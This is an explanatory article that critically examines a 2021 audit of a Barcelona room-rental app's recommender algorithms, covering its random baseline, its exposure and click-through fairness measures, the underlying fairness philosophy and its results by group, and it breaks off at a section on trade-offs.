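# Equity and effectiveness of room-rental matching algorithms: the 2021 study by Solans, Fabbri, Calsamiglia, Castillo and Bonchi

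## What did the study examine, and what can its design show?

Recommender systems are programs that choose which few items a user sees first, out of more than anyone could look through. Shops use them for products and streaming services for films. On some platforms the items are people, so the program affects both the users who receive the list and the users who could appear on it. Economists call a market two-sided when a platform brings together two groups that need each other, such as drivers and passengers. Renting out rooms in shared flats is a two-sided market, and a suggestion can succeed only if both people like it.

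In 2021 Solans, Fabbri and colleagues published *Comparing Equity and Effectiveness of Different Algorithms*, an audit of the recommender system inside a room-rental app. They did not name the company. The study appeared as a poster paper at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), held online that May. David Solans and Carlos Castillo worked at Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Francesco Fabbri at the research centre Eurecat, and the economist Caterina Calsamiglia at the institute IPEG, all in Barcelona. Francesco Bonchi worked at the ISI Foundation in Turin and at Eurecat.

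The researchers asked how effective the different methods of recommending tenants were, and whether the methods based on machine learning produced disparities between groups of users. For both questions, they wanted to measure the average effect of using machine learning and the effect of each model. The company gave them full access to the app's algorithms and usage records, which outside researchers rarely get.

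### How the app brings people together

The app has two kinds of user. Listers have a room to let, either as landlords or as people who want a flatmate. Seekers are looking for a room. About 4% of users are both.

For each room, the app assembles a pool of seekers who qualify, for instance because they are searching in the room's area. It picks about 20 profiles from the pool and shows them to the lister as an ordered list. The lister may send a request to any of these seekers. The app notifies each seeker who gets a request, and the seeker can accept it, reject it or leave it pending until the room is gone. If the seeker accepts, the two have a match, and the app opens a chat in which they can arrange a viewing and perhaps agree on a contract, though a match may not lead to a rental.

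The arrangement resembles a dating app, as Solans and colleagues remark, but only one side browses. If the app never puts a seeker on a list, that seeker gets no requests through it, however suitable they are.

Solans and colleagues name three places where bias could appear: the order in which a system ranks seekers, the listers' choice among those seekers, and the seekers' answers. They do not measure bias that could appear earlier, when the preferences a lister has selected for the room remove some seekers from the pool before any algorithm has chosen anyone. They give location as an example of these criteria and do not list the others.

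How much this matters depends on what listers can ask for and how strictly the app enforces it. *Managing Congestion in Two-Sided Platforms* (Calsamiglia, Doval and colleagues, 2023) gives some indication, using Barcelona data from a large room-rental platform. Like the audited app, that platform is unnamed, and the two may or may not belong to the same company. Listers specified an age range for the tenant for 80% of the 45,462 rooms in the sample, on average from about 20 to 36. They specified a gender for 27% of rooms, usually female, and an occupation for a quarter, mostly to exclude students. The platform did not strictly filter by these preferences, since people searching often saw rooms whose landlords wanted someone of a different age. But if listers on the audited app had similar preferences and the app did enforce them, a 50-year-old seeker would be missing from many pools. The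 audit could not detect this by comparing algorithms, because all of them, including the random one, drew on the same pool.

### The random baseline and the five ranking models

Throughout the study, the app filled some of the places on its lists with seekers drawn at random from the pool. The company did this to monitor its machine-learning systems in real time. This random baseline (BSL) gave the researchers a control, showing what happens when seekers are listed without any attempt to predict whom the lister will like.

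Whichever ranking model the company was running filled the remaining places. The company used five models over the life of the app, of three kinds. Collaborative filtering predicts a user's choices from the past choices of users who behaved similarly. Matrix factorization represents each user as a short list of numbers, fitted to past behaviour, and predicts a choice from how well two users' lists align; the company's version also used features of the rooms. XGBoost, used for the last three models, builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees.

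| System | Method | What the training maximised | Recommendations | Listers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BSL | Random draw | Nothing | 1.78 million | 35,720 |
| CF | Collaborative filtering | Chance of a request | 200,590 | 15,350 |
| MF | Matrix factorization | Not given | 2.54 million | 9,780 |
| XGB-1 | XGBoost | Chance of a request | 396,540 | 4,020 |
| XGB-2 | XGBoost | Chance of a match | 237,660 | 10,470 |
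| XGB-3 | XGBoost | Chance of a match that leads to a rental | 384,310 | 3,800 |

The third column follows the description that Solans and colleagues give alongside their data. Earlier in the paper, where they set out the platform, they write that every ranking model had the same objective, namely to maximise the expected probability of a match. Both statements cannot be right. The detailed one is more credible, partly because the authors rely on it later, when they explain a result for XGB-2 by the fact that its training aimed at matches. (There is a smaller inconsistency in the number of models: the poster that Solans and colleagues showed at the conference gives six, perhaps because it counts the baseline.)

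How to interpret a model's results depends on what it was built to maximise. A model that maximises requests is likely to put the most sought-after seekers at the top of everyone's list, whether or not they are likely to answer. If it then does badly on acceptances, the fault may lie in the target that the company set and not in the method. XGB-3's target was actual rentals, but none of the data fields that the authors describe records whether a tenancy followed a match. The study can therefore compare XGB-3 with the other models on requests and matches, but not on rentals.

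### The records

The platform operates in several large cities worldwide, and the researchers chose Barcelona because it had the most users. Their dataset runs from January 2017 through June 2019, a period of 30 months rather than the two years stated in the abstract. It covers 61,997 users in 4,296,000 rows. Each row records one recommendation, including the room, its lister, the seeker the app suggested, the seeker's position on the list and the score the ranking system assigned. If the lister sent a request, the row also includes the request and the seeker's response. The dataset gives the age, gender, level of studies, occupation and spoken languages of both listers and seekers.

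The recommendation counts in the table above, which come from Solans and colleagues' own summary of their data, add up to about 5.54 million, some 1.24 million more than the number of rows in the data. Some rows may count towards more than one system, as could happen if the random draw and a model both picked the same seeker, but the paper does not mention the gap. The discrepancy need not distort the rates it reports, but it means that readers cannot tell exactly which records were used to calculate each one.

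### The four groupings

The researchers looked for characteristics that might lead to discrimination in housing and that they could observe in the data. They settled on four.

Users declare their gender as male or female when they register, and the researchers dropped those who had left it blank. They labelled users aged 18–34 millennials, those aged 35–54 generation X and those aged 55–75 baby boomers, and grouped everyone else as outliers.

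For language, the researchers compared users of the app's main languages in Barcelona (Catalan, Spanish, English and Italian) with users who had indicated others, such as Arabic. They labelled the majority group "Spa-Eng-Ita", omitting Catalan because practically all its speakers also spoke Spanish. Language is a loose proxy for origin, since a German exchange student and a Moroccan building worker could both fall into the minority group, while a Colombian would be in the majority.

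The app does not ask about sexual orientation, so for the fourth grouping the researchers searched room descriptions and personal profiles for variants of the phrase "gay friendly". Such phrases show a declared attitude rather than the writer's orientation, since straight people also write them and many gay people do not.

They included it anyway because of an experiment for Barcelona city council, which Fitó (2020) reports in detail in *La clau pot ser un nom* ("The key may be a name"). Fitó sent 2,000 enquiries from invented couples, two for each of 1,000 flats that estate agencies were advertising on six property websites. The two enquiries were worded much the same but gave different names. For half of the flats, one couple had local names and the other had Arabic names. For the other half, one couple was a man and a woman and the other was of the same sex, and the message stated that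 they were a couple.

Agencies answered 56.6% of enquiries from couples with local names and 37.8% of those from couples with Arabic names. They offered an immediate viewing to 17.4% of the couples with local names and 9.8% of those with Arabic names. Same-sex couples got replies about as often as mixed couples, and chance could easily explain the small difference. They got fewer offers of a viewing, 14.8% against 18.6%, and nearly all of that gap came from male couples, who were 7.2 percentage points behind mixed couples, while female couples were 0.4 points behind. Gender also had a separate effect. In the experiment on origin, agencies answered 57.2% of enquiries signed by a woman and 37.2% of those signed by a man.

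These figures are a good reason to look at origin, gender and orientation in Barcelona's rental market. They apply less directly to the app, because Fitó tested agencies that let whole flats, at average rents well over €1,000 a month, while a lister on the app may be choosing someone to live with. Fitó notes that one of the large property websites had a "gay friendly" filter for shared flats, later renamed "LGTB friendly", and that about a tenth of its shared-flat advertisements used it. Leaving out the label did not mean that an advertisement was hostile, and the same is true of leaving out the phrase in the audited app.

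### Real users or invented ones

Algorithm auditors use a method similar to Fitó's. They write programs that impersonate users, known as sock puppets, and observe what the platform shows each one. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) did this on American property sites in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*. They found that the number and type of housing advertisements varied with the simulated user's race, and that property recommendations varied with gender. Solans and colleagues cite this audit as finding no significant differences by age or race, which does not match the audit's abstract.

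*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that researchers using sock puppets can vary the inputs carefully, much as they do with paired letters, which makes the statistics more rigorous. If two profiles are identical except for gender and the platform treats them differently, little besides gender could explain the difference. The method cannot easily show what would happen next, because an invented seeker has no real preferences about which rooms to accept.

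Access to the app's internal records let Solans and colleagues follow millions of suggestions made to real people through to the answer, and they knew which algorithm had made each one. But real seekers differ in many ways at once. If women receive more requests than men, the records alone cannot show whether listers prefer women, or whether the women on the app are more often students or write better profiles.

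The study's random baseline does not depend on who the seekers are, so any gap between groups under it has to come from the users, through what the listers want and how the seekers present themselves. If the gap is wider or narrower under a ranking model, the model is the likely cause. The study can therefore provide some evidence of what the algorithms added, although it cannot fully explain the gaps that were already there.

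### How far the comparisons can be trusted

The comparison between random and ranked suggestions is the stronger part of the design. It was a within-subjects A/B test, in which both kinds ran at the same time and a lister could get one kind on one visit and the other on the next, or a mixture in a single list. This largely rules out the possibility that one system did better only because it ran in September, when students arrive, or served easier customers.

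However, Solans and colleagues do not state how the app mixed the two kinds of suggestion within a list, which could matter because position strongly affects attention. On the platform that Calsamiglia and colleagues studied, where seekers browse rooms, the first place on the page drew over 15% of all clicks and the tenth about 4%. If the audited app tended to put the ranked seekers above the random ones, some of the models' apparent advantage would come from the placement.

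The results may also be affected by interference, which occurs when the treatment of one subject changes the outcome of another. Johari, Li and Weintraub (2020), in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, analysed this problem mathematically for rental platforms and showed that it affects the estimates from the usual kinds of experiment. Here, a lister has one room and will send only so many requests, so a request to a seeker the model suggested may replace one that a randomly drawn seeker on the same list would otherwise have received. In that case, the measured difference overstates what the app would gain by switching entirely from one system to the other.

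Comparisons among the five ranking models are much less reliable. The company introduced the models at different stages, and the authors do not report when. They write that their summary table gives the periods, but the published table does not include them. Rents and users may have differed between a model from early 2017 and one from 2019.

The paper contains evidence that the users did differ between models. Among the listers who received suggestions from CF, 11.45% belonged to the minority language group, compared with 0.20% for XGB-3. A ranking model influences which seekers appear but does not pick the listers, so the difference must have another cause, perhaps a change in who used the app, in how the company assigned listers to models, or in how it recorded languages. This also somewhat weakens the comparison of any single model with the baseline, because the baseline figures appear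 to pool all 30 months and the authors do not mention matching them to the months in which each model ran.

The models also depended on one another, because each new version learned from records of how people had behaved on the app, and that behaviour depended partly on whom earlier versions had shown them. If CF rarely listed older seekers, later models would have few requests to older seekers to learn from, and a bias could grow from version to version. Solans and colleagues acknowledge this possible feedback loop as a limitation but leave it outside the scope of the paper, treating each model as an isolated case. If XGB-3 serves some group worse than XGB-2 does, the cause might therefore be the new training target, the different set of listers or the patterns that XGB-2 left in the data, and the published figures cannot separate these explanations.

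## How did the study measure effectiveness and equity?

Solans and colleagues compared random suggestions with ranked ones by measuring how useful they were to people on each side of the rental, using the three steps that the app records: recommendation, request and acceptance. They assumed that people on both sides want to find someone with little effort, and they used two measures for each side. Because the two sides have opposite interests over the rent, the researchers also compared the average price of rooms in accepted requests, excluding rooms below €200 or above €1,000 a month.

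### The measures for listers

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) is a score from 0 to 1 for how near the top of a list the useful suggestions stand. Here a suggestion is useful if the lister sent that seeker a request. Each place on the list has a weight, which shrinks on the way down:

weight of place i = 1 / log₂(1 + i)

The first three places in a list have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, and the twentieth has 0.23. The list's nDCG is the sum of the weights of the places that drew requests, divided by the highest sum possible for the same number of requests. If a lister sees three profiles and sends requests to the first and third, the weights add up to 1.5. The highest possible sum for two requests is 1.63, from the first two profiles, so the nDCG is 1.5/1.63 = 0.92.

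A random order scores well above 0 on average. If a lister sends one request from a randomly ordered list of 20, the score averages 0.35. With four requests it averages 0.55, and a lister who sends requests to everyone scores 1 whatever the order. A group of listers who send many requests will therefore tend to get a higher nDCG than a choosier group using the same system. So will a group who rarely read past the top of the list, because their requests can only go there. If the app also drew the order at random, only habits like these and chance could make groups' scores differ under the random baseline. The change in a group's score from the baseline to a model is more informative than the score itself.

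Solans and colleagues do not explain how they scored lists that mixed random and ranked seekers, or lists that drew no requests, for which the formula would divide zero by zero.

The conversion rate (CR) covers the next step:

CR = requests accepted / requests sent

A lister who sends ten requests and gets one acceptance has a CR of 10%. Requests that seekers don't answer lower the rate as much as refusals do. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many matches, since one acceptance from a single request gives 100%, while five from twenty give 25%.

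The "Conv. Rate" column in the paper's dataset summary can mislead readers, because it divides requests by recommendations, which the paper defines as the click-through rate. The random baseline's 19.37%, for example, comes from about 344,000 requests and 1.78 million recommendations.

### The measures for seekers

The click-through rate (CTR) is the share of a seeker's appearances in lists that lead to a request:

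CTR = requests received / appearances in lists

A seeker who appears in 50 lists and gets ten requests has a CTR of 20%. The paper defines the rate for one seeker but doesn't specify how the authors combined individual rates into a group figure, and the method can greatly change the result. For example, if one seeker gets one request from two appearances and another gets ten from a hundred, the average of their rates is 30%, but together they get requests on 11% of their appearances.

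Exposure is the visibility a seeker gets, and uses the same weights as nDCG. It is the sum of the weights of all the places where the seeker appeared, so someone whom the app listed once in first place and twice in third has an exposure of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. For groups, the researchers turned this into an index:

D_T = group's share of all exposure / group's share of all seekers

If a group makes up a tenth of the seekers and receives 5% of the exposure, its D_T is 0.5. A value of 1 means the group's share of exposure equals its share of seekers, and values above 1 mean the group is over-exposed.

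The index is much more sensitive for small groups than for large ones. If a majority makes up 99.5% of seekers, its D_T cannot rise above 1.005 even when the minority gets no exposure. Solans and colleagues observe that the majority groups for language and for "gay friendly" profiles stay close to 1 under every model, but the size of these groups would by itself produce much of that stability.

Seekers mostly want requests for suitable rooms and then a match, which neither measure counts. A seeker with a CTR of 50% who appears ten times gets five requests, while one with a CTR of 10% who appears a thousand times gets a hundred. The two measures therefore have to be read together, and the study later combined them.

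### Combining the measures into a trade-off

To find out whether the more accurate models were also less fair, the researchers needed one number for each model's accuracy and one for its fairness on each side of the market.

For accuracy they defined balanced nDCG. They averaged the nDCG scores of the groups within each grouping (men and women, for example), then averaged the results over the four groupings:

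balanced nDCG = ¼ × Σ over groupings [ Σ over groups nDCG(group) / number of groups ]

This gives a tiny group the same weight as a large one. If 99.5% of listers have a score of 0.50 and the remaining 0.5% have 0.40, the balanced score for that grouping is 0.45. Equal weighting is useful because an ordinary average over listers would be 0.4995, which would hide the minority's loss. But it also lets a few people change the result a lot. Under XGB-3, 0.20% of 3,800 listers, or about eight people, belonged to the minority language group. Their results determine half of the score for language, and therefore an eighth of XGB-3's balanced nDCG.

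The study measured fairness among listers by taking the standard deviation of nDCG across the groups in each grouping and averaging the four results. In the example, scores of 0.50 and 0.40 have a standard deviation of 0.05.

The measures of effectiveness and equity are not independent. If one model gives both groups an nDCG of 0.50 and another gives the majority 0.50 and the minority 0.40, the second has a lower balanced nDCG and a larger spread, both because of the minority's lower score. Whenever models differ mainly in how badly they serve the worst-off group, measured effectiveness and equity will therefore rise together. An effectiveness score that weighted every lister equally would have been a better test of whether the two conflict.

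For fairness among seekers, the authors divided each group's exposure by its CTR:

D_ind = exposure of the group / CTR of the group

They described the CTR here as the "merit observed", so that a low D_ind means a group gets less exposure than it merits. D_model is the spread of these ratios, again a standard deviation within each grouping, averaged over the four. (The formula uses the symbol for an individual's raw exposure, but raw totals would give values far above the published chart's upper limit of 1.6. The authors probably used D_T.)

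D_model depends on the overall level of click-through rates (CTRs), not just on how unequally groups are treated. Suppose that two groups each have an exposure of 1, with CTRs of 0.20 and 0.25. Their ratios of exposure to CTR are 5 and 4, and the standard deviation is 0.5. If both CTRs double, the ratios become 2.5 and 2, and the standard deviation falls to 0.25. D_model has halved, even though the first group's ratio is still 1.25 times the second's. A model that raises every group's CTR by the same proportion will therefore look fairer by this measure. Dividing the standard deviation by the average ratio would have avoided the problem.

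### Two ideas of fairness in one study

Solans and colleagues say their fairness measures are inspired by demographic parity, which requires that groups receive a good outcome at equal rates. For instance, if an agency offers viewings to 30% of the women who apply, it must also offer them to 30% of the men. Solans and colleagues cite *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, which calls this requirement statistical parity. That paper mainly proposed that a system should treat similar individuals similarly, and added parity between groups as a complementary goal.

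Critics of demographic parity usually object that it ignores real differences between groups in whatever the decision is supposed to be based on. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) makes this objection too, but it also describes parity as most suitable when the available record of who deserves the good outcome is biased, which could well be the case in housing.

The exposure measures come from separate work by Singh and Joachims. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018) treats exposure as something a ranking system distributes, with responsibilities towards the people or things it ranks. It shows how to impose several kinds of constraint on exposure, including demographic parity. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) focuses on a rule that exposure should be proportional to merit, defined as some function of an item's relevance to the user.

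D_T corresponds to demographic parity, since it equals 1 for every group when exposure per head is equal, while D_model corresponds to the merit rule. The two measures conflict whenever the groups' CTRs differ. For example, with equal exposure and CTRs of 0.20 and 0.25, D_T is 1 for both groups but D_model is above zero. If the groups are the same size, bringing D_model to zero would move their D_T values to 0.89 and 1.11. Judging whether a model was fair to seekers therefore requires deciding which target is right, and the authors do not argue for either.

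D_model also differs from the measure it is based on. In their 2019 paper, Singh and Joachims counted a disparity only when the group with more merit received more exposure per unit of merit than the other group. They made the rule one-sided because strict proportionality is often impossible. If one candidate is excellent and the rest are poor, the rest must still appear somewhere on the list, and any position gives them more exposure than they merit. In the example of CTRs of 0.20 and 0.25 with equal exposure, the group with more merit receives less exposure per unit of merit, so their measure gives a disparity of zero, while D_model gives 0.5.

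### The relation to political philosophy

Solans and colleagues base the paper's moral premises on legal and practical grounds and cite no political philosophy. They refer to the right to adequate housing, citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and to experiments and statistics on discrimination against minorities who try to rent or buy homes.

*Fairness in Ranking*, a survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2021), interprets measures of this kind philosophically, sorting fair-ranking methods by the idea of equality of opportunity that each resembles. Under formal equality of opportunity, people are judged only on relevant qualifications, with no correction for the advantages that helped some of them qualify. Substantive equality of opportunity concerns whether people have comparable chances over a lifetime. Luck egalitarianism, one version of the substantive view, holds that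 circumstances people did not choose should not affect how they fare. In practice, this can mean ranking people within their own group and taking the best from each.

Zehlike and colleagues classify exposure in proportion to merit as formal, and equal average exposure between groups as luck-egalitarian if the aim is to equalise opportunity over a lifetime. On their reading, D_model resembles the formal idea and D_T the luck-egalitarian one. They warn that such labels are hard to assign when authors do not state how circumstances affect people's qualifications, and Solans and colleagues do not state this. Castillo had earlier worked with Meike Zehlike to design DELTR, a ranking method that equalises exposure without regard to measured qualifications, which the survey classifies as luck-egalitarian.

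The luck-egalitarian idea is hard to apply to flat-sharing because circumstances and effort are difficult to separate. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a workshop of computer scientists and economists, distinguishes circumstances, such as race and social origin, from effort, for which people are responsible, but notes that circumstances can shape effort. A seeker's age is a circumstance. Writing a good profile takes effort, but it takes more for someone who has just arrived in Barcelona and speaks little Spanish.

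Some philosophers reject comparing shares altogether. *What is the point of equality?*, a 1999 paper by Elizabeth Anderson, opened a debate between luck egalitarians and relational egalitarians. Relational egalitarians care about whether people stand as equals towards one another. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) applies that debate to fairness measures and presents the relational view as a response to luck egalitarianism's problems. A relational egalitarian could object to a lister who refuses to consider Arabic speakers, even if Arabic speakers as a group had a D_T of 1.

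Another approach is to assess fairness without dividing people into groups. In *Fair allocation of exposure in recommender systems*, Do and Usunier (2023) draw on the economics of fair division and treat exposure as a scarce good. A ranking should include any improvement that harms nobody, and should otherwise give priority to the worst-off. They achieve this by counting each extra view for less the more views someone already has. Solans and colleagues plotted how unequally exposure was distributed among individual seekers, but their summary measures cover only differences between groups, so a model could score perfectly even if a few men and a few women received nearly all the attention.

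### Merit as being clicked

The weakest part of the scheme is its use of CTR as merit, because any prejudice the listers have becomes part of the standard for judging the algorithm. Suppose men and women would make equally good tenants, but listers send requests to women twice as often, so the CTRs are 0.40 for women and 0.20 for men. D_model is then zero for gender only if women get twice as much exposure as men. If the app gave both groups equal exposure, women would count as under-exposed.

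Not every such preference is prejudice. A woman may have good reasons to want another woman as a flatmate. Economists also distinguish taste-based discrimination, where the decision-maker dislikes a group, from statistical discrimination, where they use group membership to guess something else, such as whether a tenant will pay. According to CCC, better information about the person may reduce statistical discrimination but does not remedy the taste-based kind. All of these reasons lower a group's CTR in the same way.

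CTR also depends on where the system ranks people. Suppose two groups are the same size and appear equally often, and listers who look at a profile from either group send a request 40% of the time. The app always puts the first group in first place and the second group in third. If attention falls off as the weights assume, half as many listers look at the third profile as at the first, so the CTRs are 0.40 and 0.20. Exposure per appearance is 1 and 0.5. Position affects exposure and CTR in the same proportion, so dividing exposure by CTR gives 2.5 for both groups and D_model is zero, even though the app ranks one group lower for no reason. D_T would reflect the difference, since the groups' values would be 1.33 and 0.67.

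Yadav, Du and Joachims (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions*, write that clicks are plentiful but biased evidence, and that systems that learn from them often amplify existing advantages. Before using clicks to estimate merit, they correct for the bias in how the system presented the items. Solans and colleagues made no such correction. Even a corrected estimate would be a proxy, because no algorithm has access to people's true merit, as Singh, Kempe and Joachims argue in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*. The uncertainty may also be greater for some groups, such as those with few past requests to learn from. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) shows that this alone can make a ranking unfair, and proposes a criterion that amounts to a fair lottery, group by group, among the relevant candidates.

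### Exposure and benefit

A second criticism concerns exposure. In *Fair ranking*, a critical review, Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) argue that much of the field mistakes a high place on a list for a benefit to the person ranked there. They thank Fabbri for comments in their acknowledgements.

The review's example has two employers and six workers, three red and three blue. The first, second and third places on a list receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of an employer's attention. The first employer sees a red worker followed by two blue ones, and the second sees a blue worker followed by two red ones, so each group has a total exposure of 1. But the second employer is prejudiced and skips the blue worker, which effectively moves the two red workers up to first and second place. The red group now receives 1.5 of actual attention and the blue group 0.4, but a measure like D_T would still be 1 for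 both.

The same could happen on the rental app, where a seeker might appear at the top of many lists belonging to people who would never accept them. Timing also matters, because exposure helps a seeker only while the room is available. Patro and colleagues make the same point about job candidates and vacancies. But the exposure formula gives first place the same value on the day a room is listed as on the day before it is taken.

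They also object that the weights for each place are uncertain, because attention depends on the details of the screen. Solans and colleagues used a common formula and report no check of it against the app's own data. The formula may still be close. It gives the tenth place a weight of 0.29, and on the room-rental platform that Calsamiglia and colleagues studied, that place drew roughly a quarter as many clicks as the first. However, those clicks came from seekers browsing rooms, and listers scrolling through about 20 faces may behave differently.

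### Why use these measures at all?

The best argument for measuring exposure is an example from Singh and Joachims's 2019 paper. An employer has ten candidates. Each of the five men has a 0.89 chance of being relevant, and each of the five women has a 0.88 chance. A system that sorts by relevance puts all the men first, and that order gets the highest possible score on standard accuracy measures such as nDCG. With the weights used in the rental study, the men's D_T would be 1.30 and the women's 0.70. Only a measure of exposure would reveal that a difference of one percentage point in relevance had produced a gap of nearly two to one in visibility.

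Exposure is also the part of the process that the company controls, because it decides whom listers see but cannot make them like anyone. Another advantage of D_T is that it can be calculated without judging anyone's merit.

The random baseline makes up for some of the other faults, since listers' prejudices also affect requests under random selection. Solans and colleagues say that CTR in that case may better reflect listers' "raw" preferences. They could have gone further and used each group's baseline CTR as the measure of merit for every model. Listers' prejudices would still count as merit, but a model could no longer improve its D_model merely by raising CTR, and a group that it pushed down the list would no longer seem to deserve less exposure as a result.

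## Whom did the algorithms help, and was there a trade-off?

On average, the ranking models gave listers somewhat better lists than random selection did, and seekers accepted a slightly larger share of listers' requests. However, the models differed widely, and some groups gained nothing.

### The lists that listers saw

The average nDCG was 0.42 under the random baseline, close to the 0.43 expected by chance when a lister picks two seekers from a list of 20. It rose to 0.49 with the ranking models. For a lister who sends only one request, that gain is about the same as moving the chosen seeker from fourth place to third.

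When Solans and colleagues pooled the ranking models and compared them with the baseline, only listers with "gay friendly" wording did worse. Their nDCG was 2.3% lower, a difference of about 0.01. The paper's tables imply that roughly 207 such listers received random suggestions and at most about 250 received ranked ones, so chance could easily explain such a small difference.

Among the individual models, XGB-2 was one of the best for most groups, and MF was the most even across groups. CF did worse than random for men, millennials, speakers of the majority languages and listers without "gay friendly" wording. That last group made up 99.5% of CF's listers, so CF was worse than random for its listers overall. One possible reason is that it recommended only 794 different seekers to 15,350 listers, while the baseline recommended 6,760. Collaborative filtering also has little data on new users,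 and a rental app always has many of them.

MF was also the only model that improved on random selection for listers in the minority language group, although this group gained when the researchers combined all the models. MF produced 68% of the ranked recommendations, so the combined results for "ranking" may largely reflect its performance, which would explain the group's gain.

### Who was visible

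The ranking models concentrated exposure on fewer seekers than the baseline did, with a longer tail of very visible people in every grouping. The effect was strongest among women, millennials, minority-language speakers and seekers without "gay friendly" wording.

Solans and colleagues chart the increase but do not quantify it, and some of it may come from combining the models. Exposure adds up over all of a seeker's appearances, and XGB-1 showed each of its seekers 328 times on average, compared with 47 for XGB-2. Combining models with such different averages would widen the distribution of exposure even if each model had spread exposure evenly among its own seekers.

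Listers can waste effort when many of them pursue the same few seekers, since each seeker needs only one room. In simulations based on their Barcelona data, Calsamiglia and colleagues found that more personalised rankings raised both the value of a match to the user and congestion, in which many users pursue the same few options. The simulated users were seekers choosing rooms, but congestion can also occur when listers choose seekers. It is more likely when users have similar tastes, because a personalised system then recommends the same options to all of them.

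Women received more exposure per person than men under most models. Millennials received about their proportional share, or slightly more under the later models, and older seekers generally received less. Exposure for the two small minorities varied much more from model to model. Judging by the scales of the published charts, D_T fell to about 0.4 for minority-language seekers under at least one system. It ranged from about 0.8 to 1.4 for "gay friendly" seekers, so some models gave them more than their share.

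### Groups of three and eight people

How much these swings mean depends on how many people were in each group. The paper gives percentages, but multiplying them by the number of listers and seekers for each system yields approximate head counts:

| System | Minority-language listers | Minority-language seekers | "Gay friendly" listers | "Gay friendly" seekers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BSL | 1,875 | 709 | 207 | 39 |
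| CF | 1,758 | 136 | 83 | 3 |
| MF | 182 | 74 | 68 | 63 |
| XGB-1 | 223 | 37 | 30 | 10 |
| XGB-2 | 117 | 25 | 55 | 37 |
| XGB-3 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 26 |

The dataset's four million rows do not solve this problem, because a thousand rows about one seeker give a good estimate of how listers respond to that person but little information about the group.

Ferrara, Cozzi, Bonchi and colleagues later calculated, in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), how large a group must be before even the most extreme result could count as statistical evidence of discrimination. If 90% of the population misses out on a good outcome, the group needs at least 35 members, all of whom miss out. In smaller groups, this is too likely to happen by chance. All eight members of a group would miss out 43% of the time.

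The threshold of 35 does not apply exactly to the rental study, which mostly used averages rather than one yes-or-no outcome per person. Still, a result for three or eight people describes little beyond those people. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites research showing that ordinary sampling fluctuation can reverse the conclusion of a fairness audit. Solans and colleagues report no confidence intervals in their text, and the only significance test they describe concerns prices.

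### Requests

Listers sent a request after 19.4% of random recommendations. The rate was 20.3% for XGB-1, 22.4% for MF, 22.8% for CF, 26.3% for XGB-3 and 35.6% for XGB-2.

Solans and colleagues suggest that XGB-2 did well because it was trained to produce matches, which made it better at finding seekers who would interest the listers. That cannot be the whole explanation, since CF and XGB-1 were trained directly for requests and got far fewer requests than XGB-2. XGB-2 may also have had more records to learn from, or users who were easier to serve.

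The researchers then compared CTRs between groups of seekers. The rates in their charts reach about 55%, which is too high to match the totals above for groups as large as men or women, so they probably averaged each seeker's rate instead of pooling all the requests.

Millennials had the highest click-through rate under every system, including the baseline, so the age gap must come at least partly from the listers' preferences or the seekers' profiles. XGB-2 and XGB-3 narrowed the gap but did not close it. Men's and women's rates differed clearly under every system except XGB-2. Seekers without "gay friendly" wording had an average advantage of 5%, which disappeared under XGB-3.

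The most striking result is for language. Under random selection, minority-language seekers had a slightly higher CTR than the majority, but all three XGBoost models reversed the order, XGB-2 most strongly. The algorithms may have created a disadvantage that the listers' own choices had not, but XGB-2's figure comes from about 25 minority-language seekers and XGB-3's from about eight. The group also made up 10.5% of the baseline's seekers and no more than 3.1% under any XGBoost model, so many of the people in the baseline figure probably used the app at a different time than those in the XGBoost figures.

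### Acceptances

Under the baseline, seekers accepted 10.36% of requests, so a lister had to send about ten to get one match. The groups differed little, but men had a lower conversion rate than women and a higher nDCG. Solans and colleagues interpret this to mean that men saw more relevant recommendations but were refused more often. Since the recommendations were in random order for everyone, a simpler explanation is that men sent requests more freely. That would raise their nDCG automatically, and it would lower their acceptance rate if the extra requests went to seekers less likely to be interested.

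Ranking raised the conversion rate on average, but not for baby boomers or minority-language listers. The changes were small. The scale of the chart that combines the models runs from a loss of one percentage point to a gain of two, and a two-point gain would reduce requests per match from 9.7 to 8.1.

XGB-3 and CF improved the acceptance rate most, although CF also produced the largest differences between age groups. XGB-2 had the smallest differences by age and gender. MF and XGB-1 lowered the rate for every group except "gay friendly" listers. The reported average improvement probably counts each lister equally. Counting each request equally might show that ranking lowered the acceptance rate, because 74% of listers' requests to ranked seekers were made under MF and XGB-1.

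Congestion could explain why MF and XGB-1 did badly. Seekers recommended by MF received an average of 73 requests, and those recommended by XGB-1 received 66, more than under any other system (the baseline is 51). People who receive that many can accept only a small share. CF fits this explanation less well, since its seekers received an average of 58 requests and its conversion rate still rose.

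In the paper's introduction, Solans and colleagues state that machine learning increased the probability of a match for most users. They do not publish the number of matches per recommendation, which would test this directly. MF led to more requests than the baseline, so it could have produced more matches per recommendation even with a lower acceptance rate, if that rate stayed above about 9.0%. XGB-1 barely increased requests, so its acceptance rate would have had to stay above 9.9%.

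### Prices

The rooms in accepted requests cost slightly more under ranking than under the baseline. The average monthly price was €425.04 against €414.77 when averaged over listers, and €423.78 against €412.77 when averaged over seekers. The researchers also compared the price of rooms in each lister group's accepted requests with the price of the rooms that group had advertised. A few differences exceeded 3%, but none of these exceeded 10% or was statistically significant. For seekers, they found no significant difference in price for any group or model.

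Solans and colleagues summarise this on their poster as no difference in income, but the data support a narrower claim. A match means only that someone was willing to discuss the room, so these are advertised prices, not agreed rents. The averages also leave out listers who never got a match. If an algorithm made it harder for a group to find tenants, that group would lose income even if these prices stayed the same.

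### Was there a trade-off?

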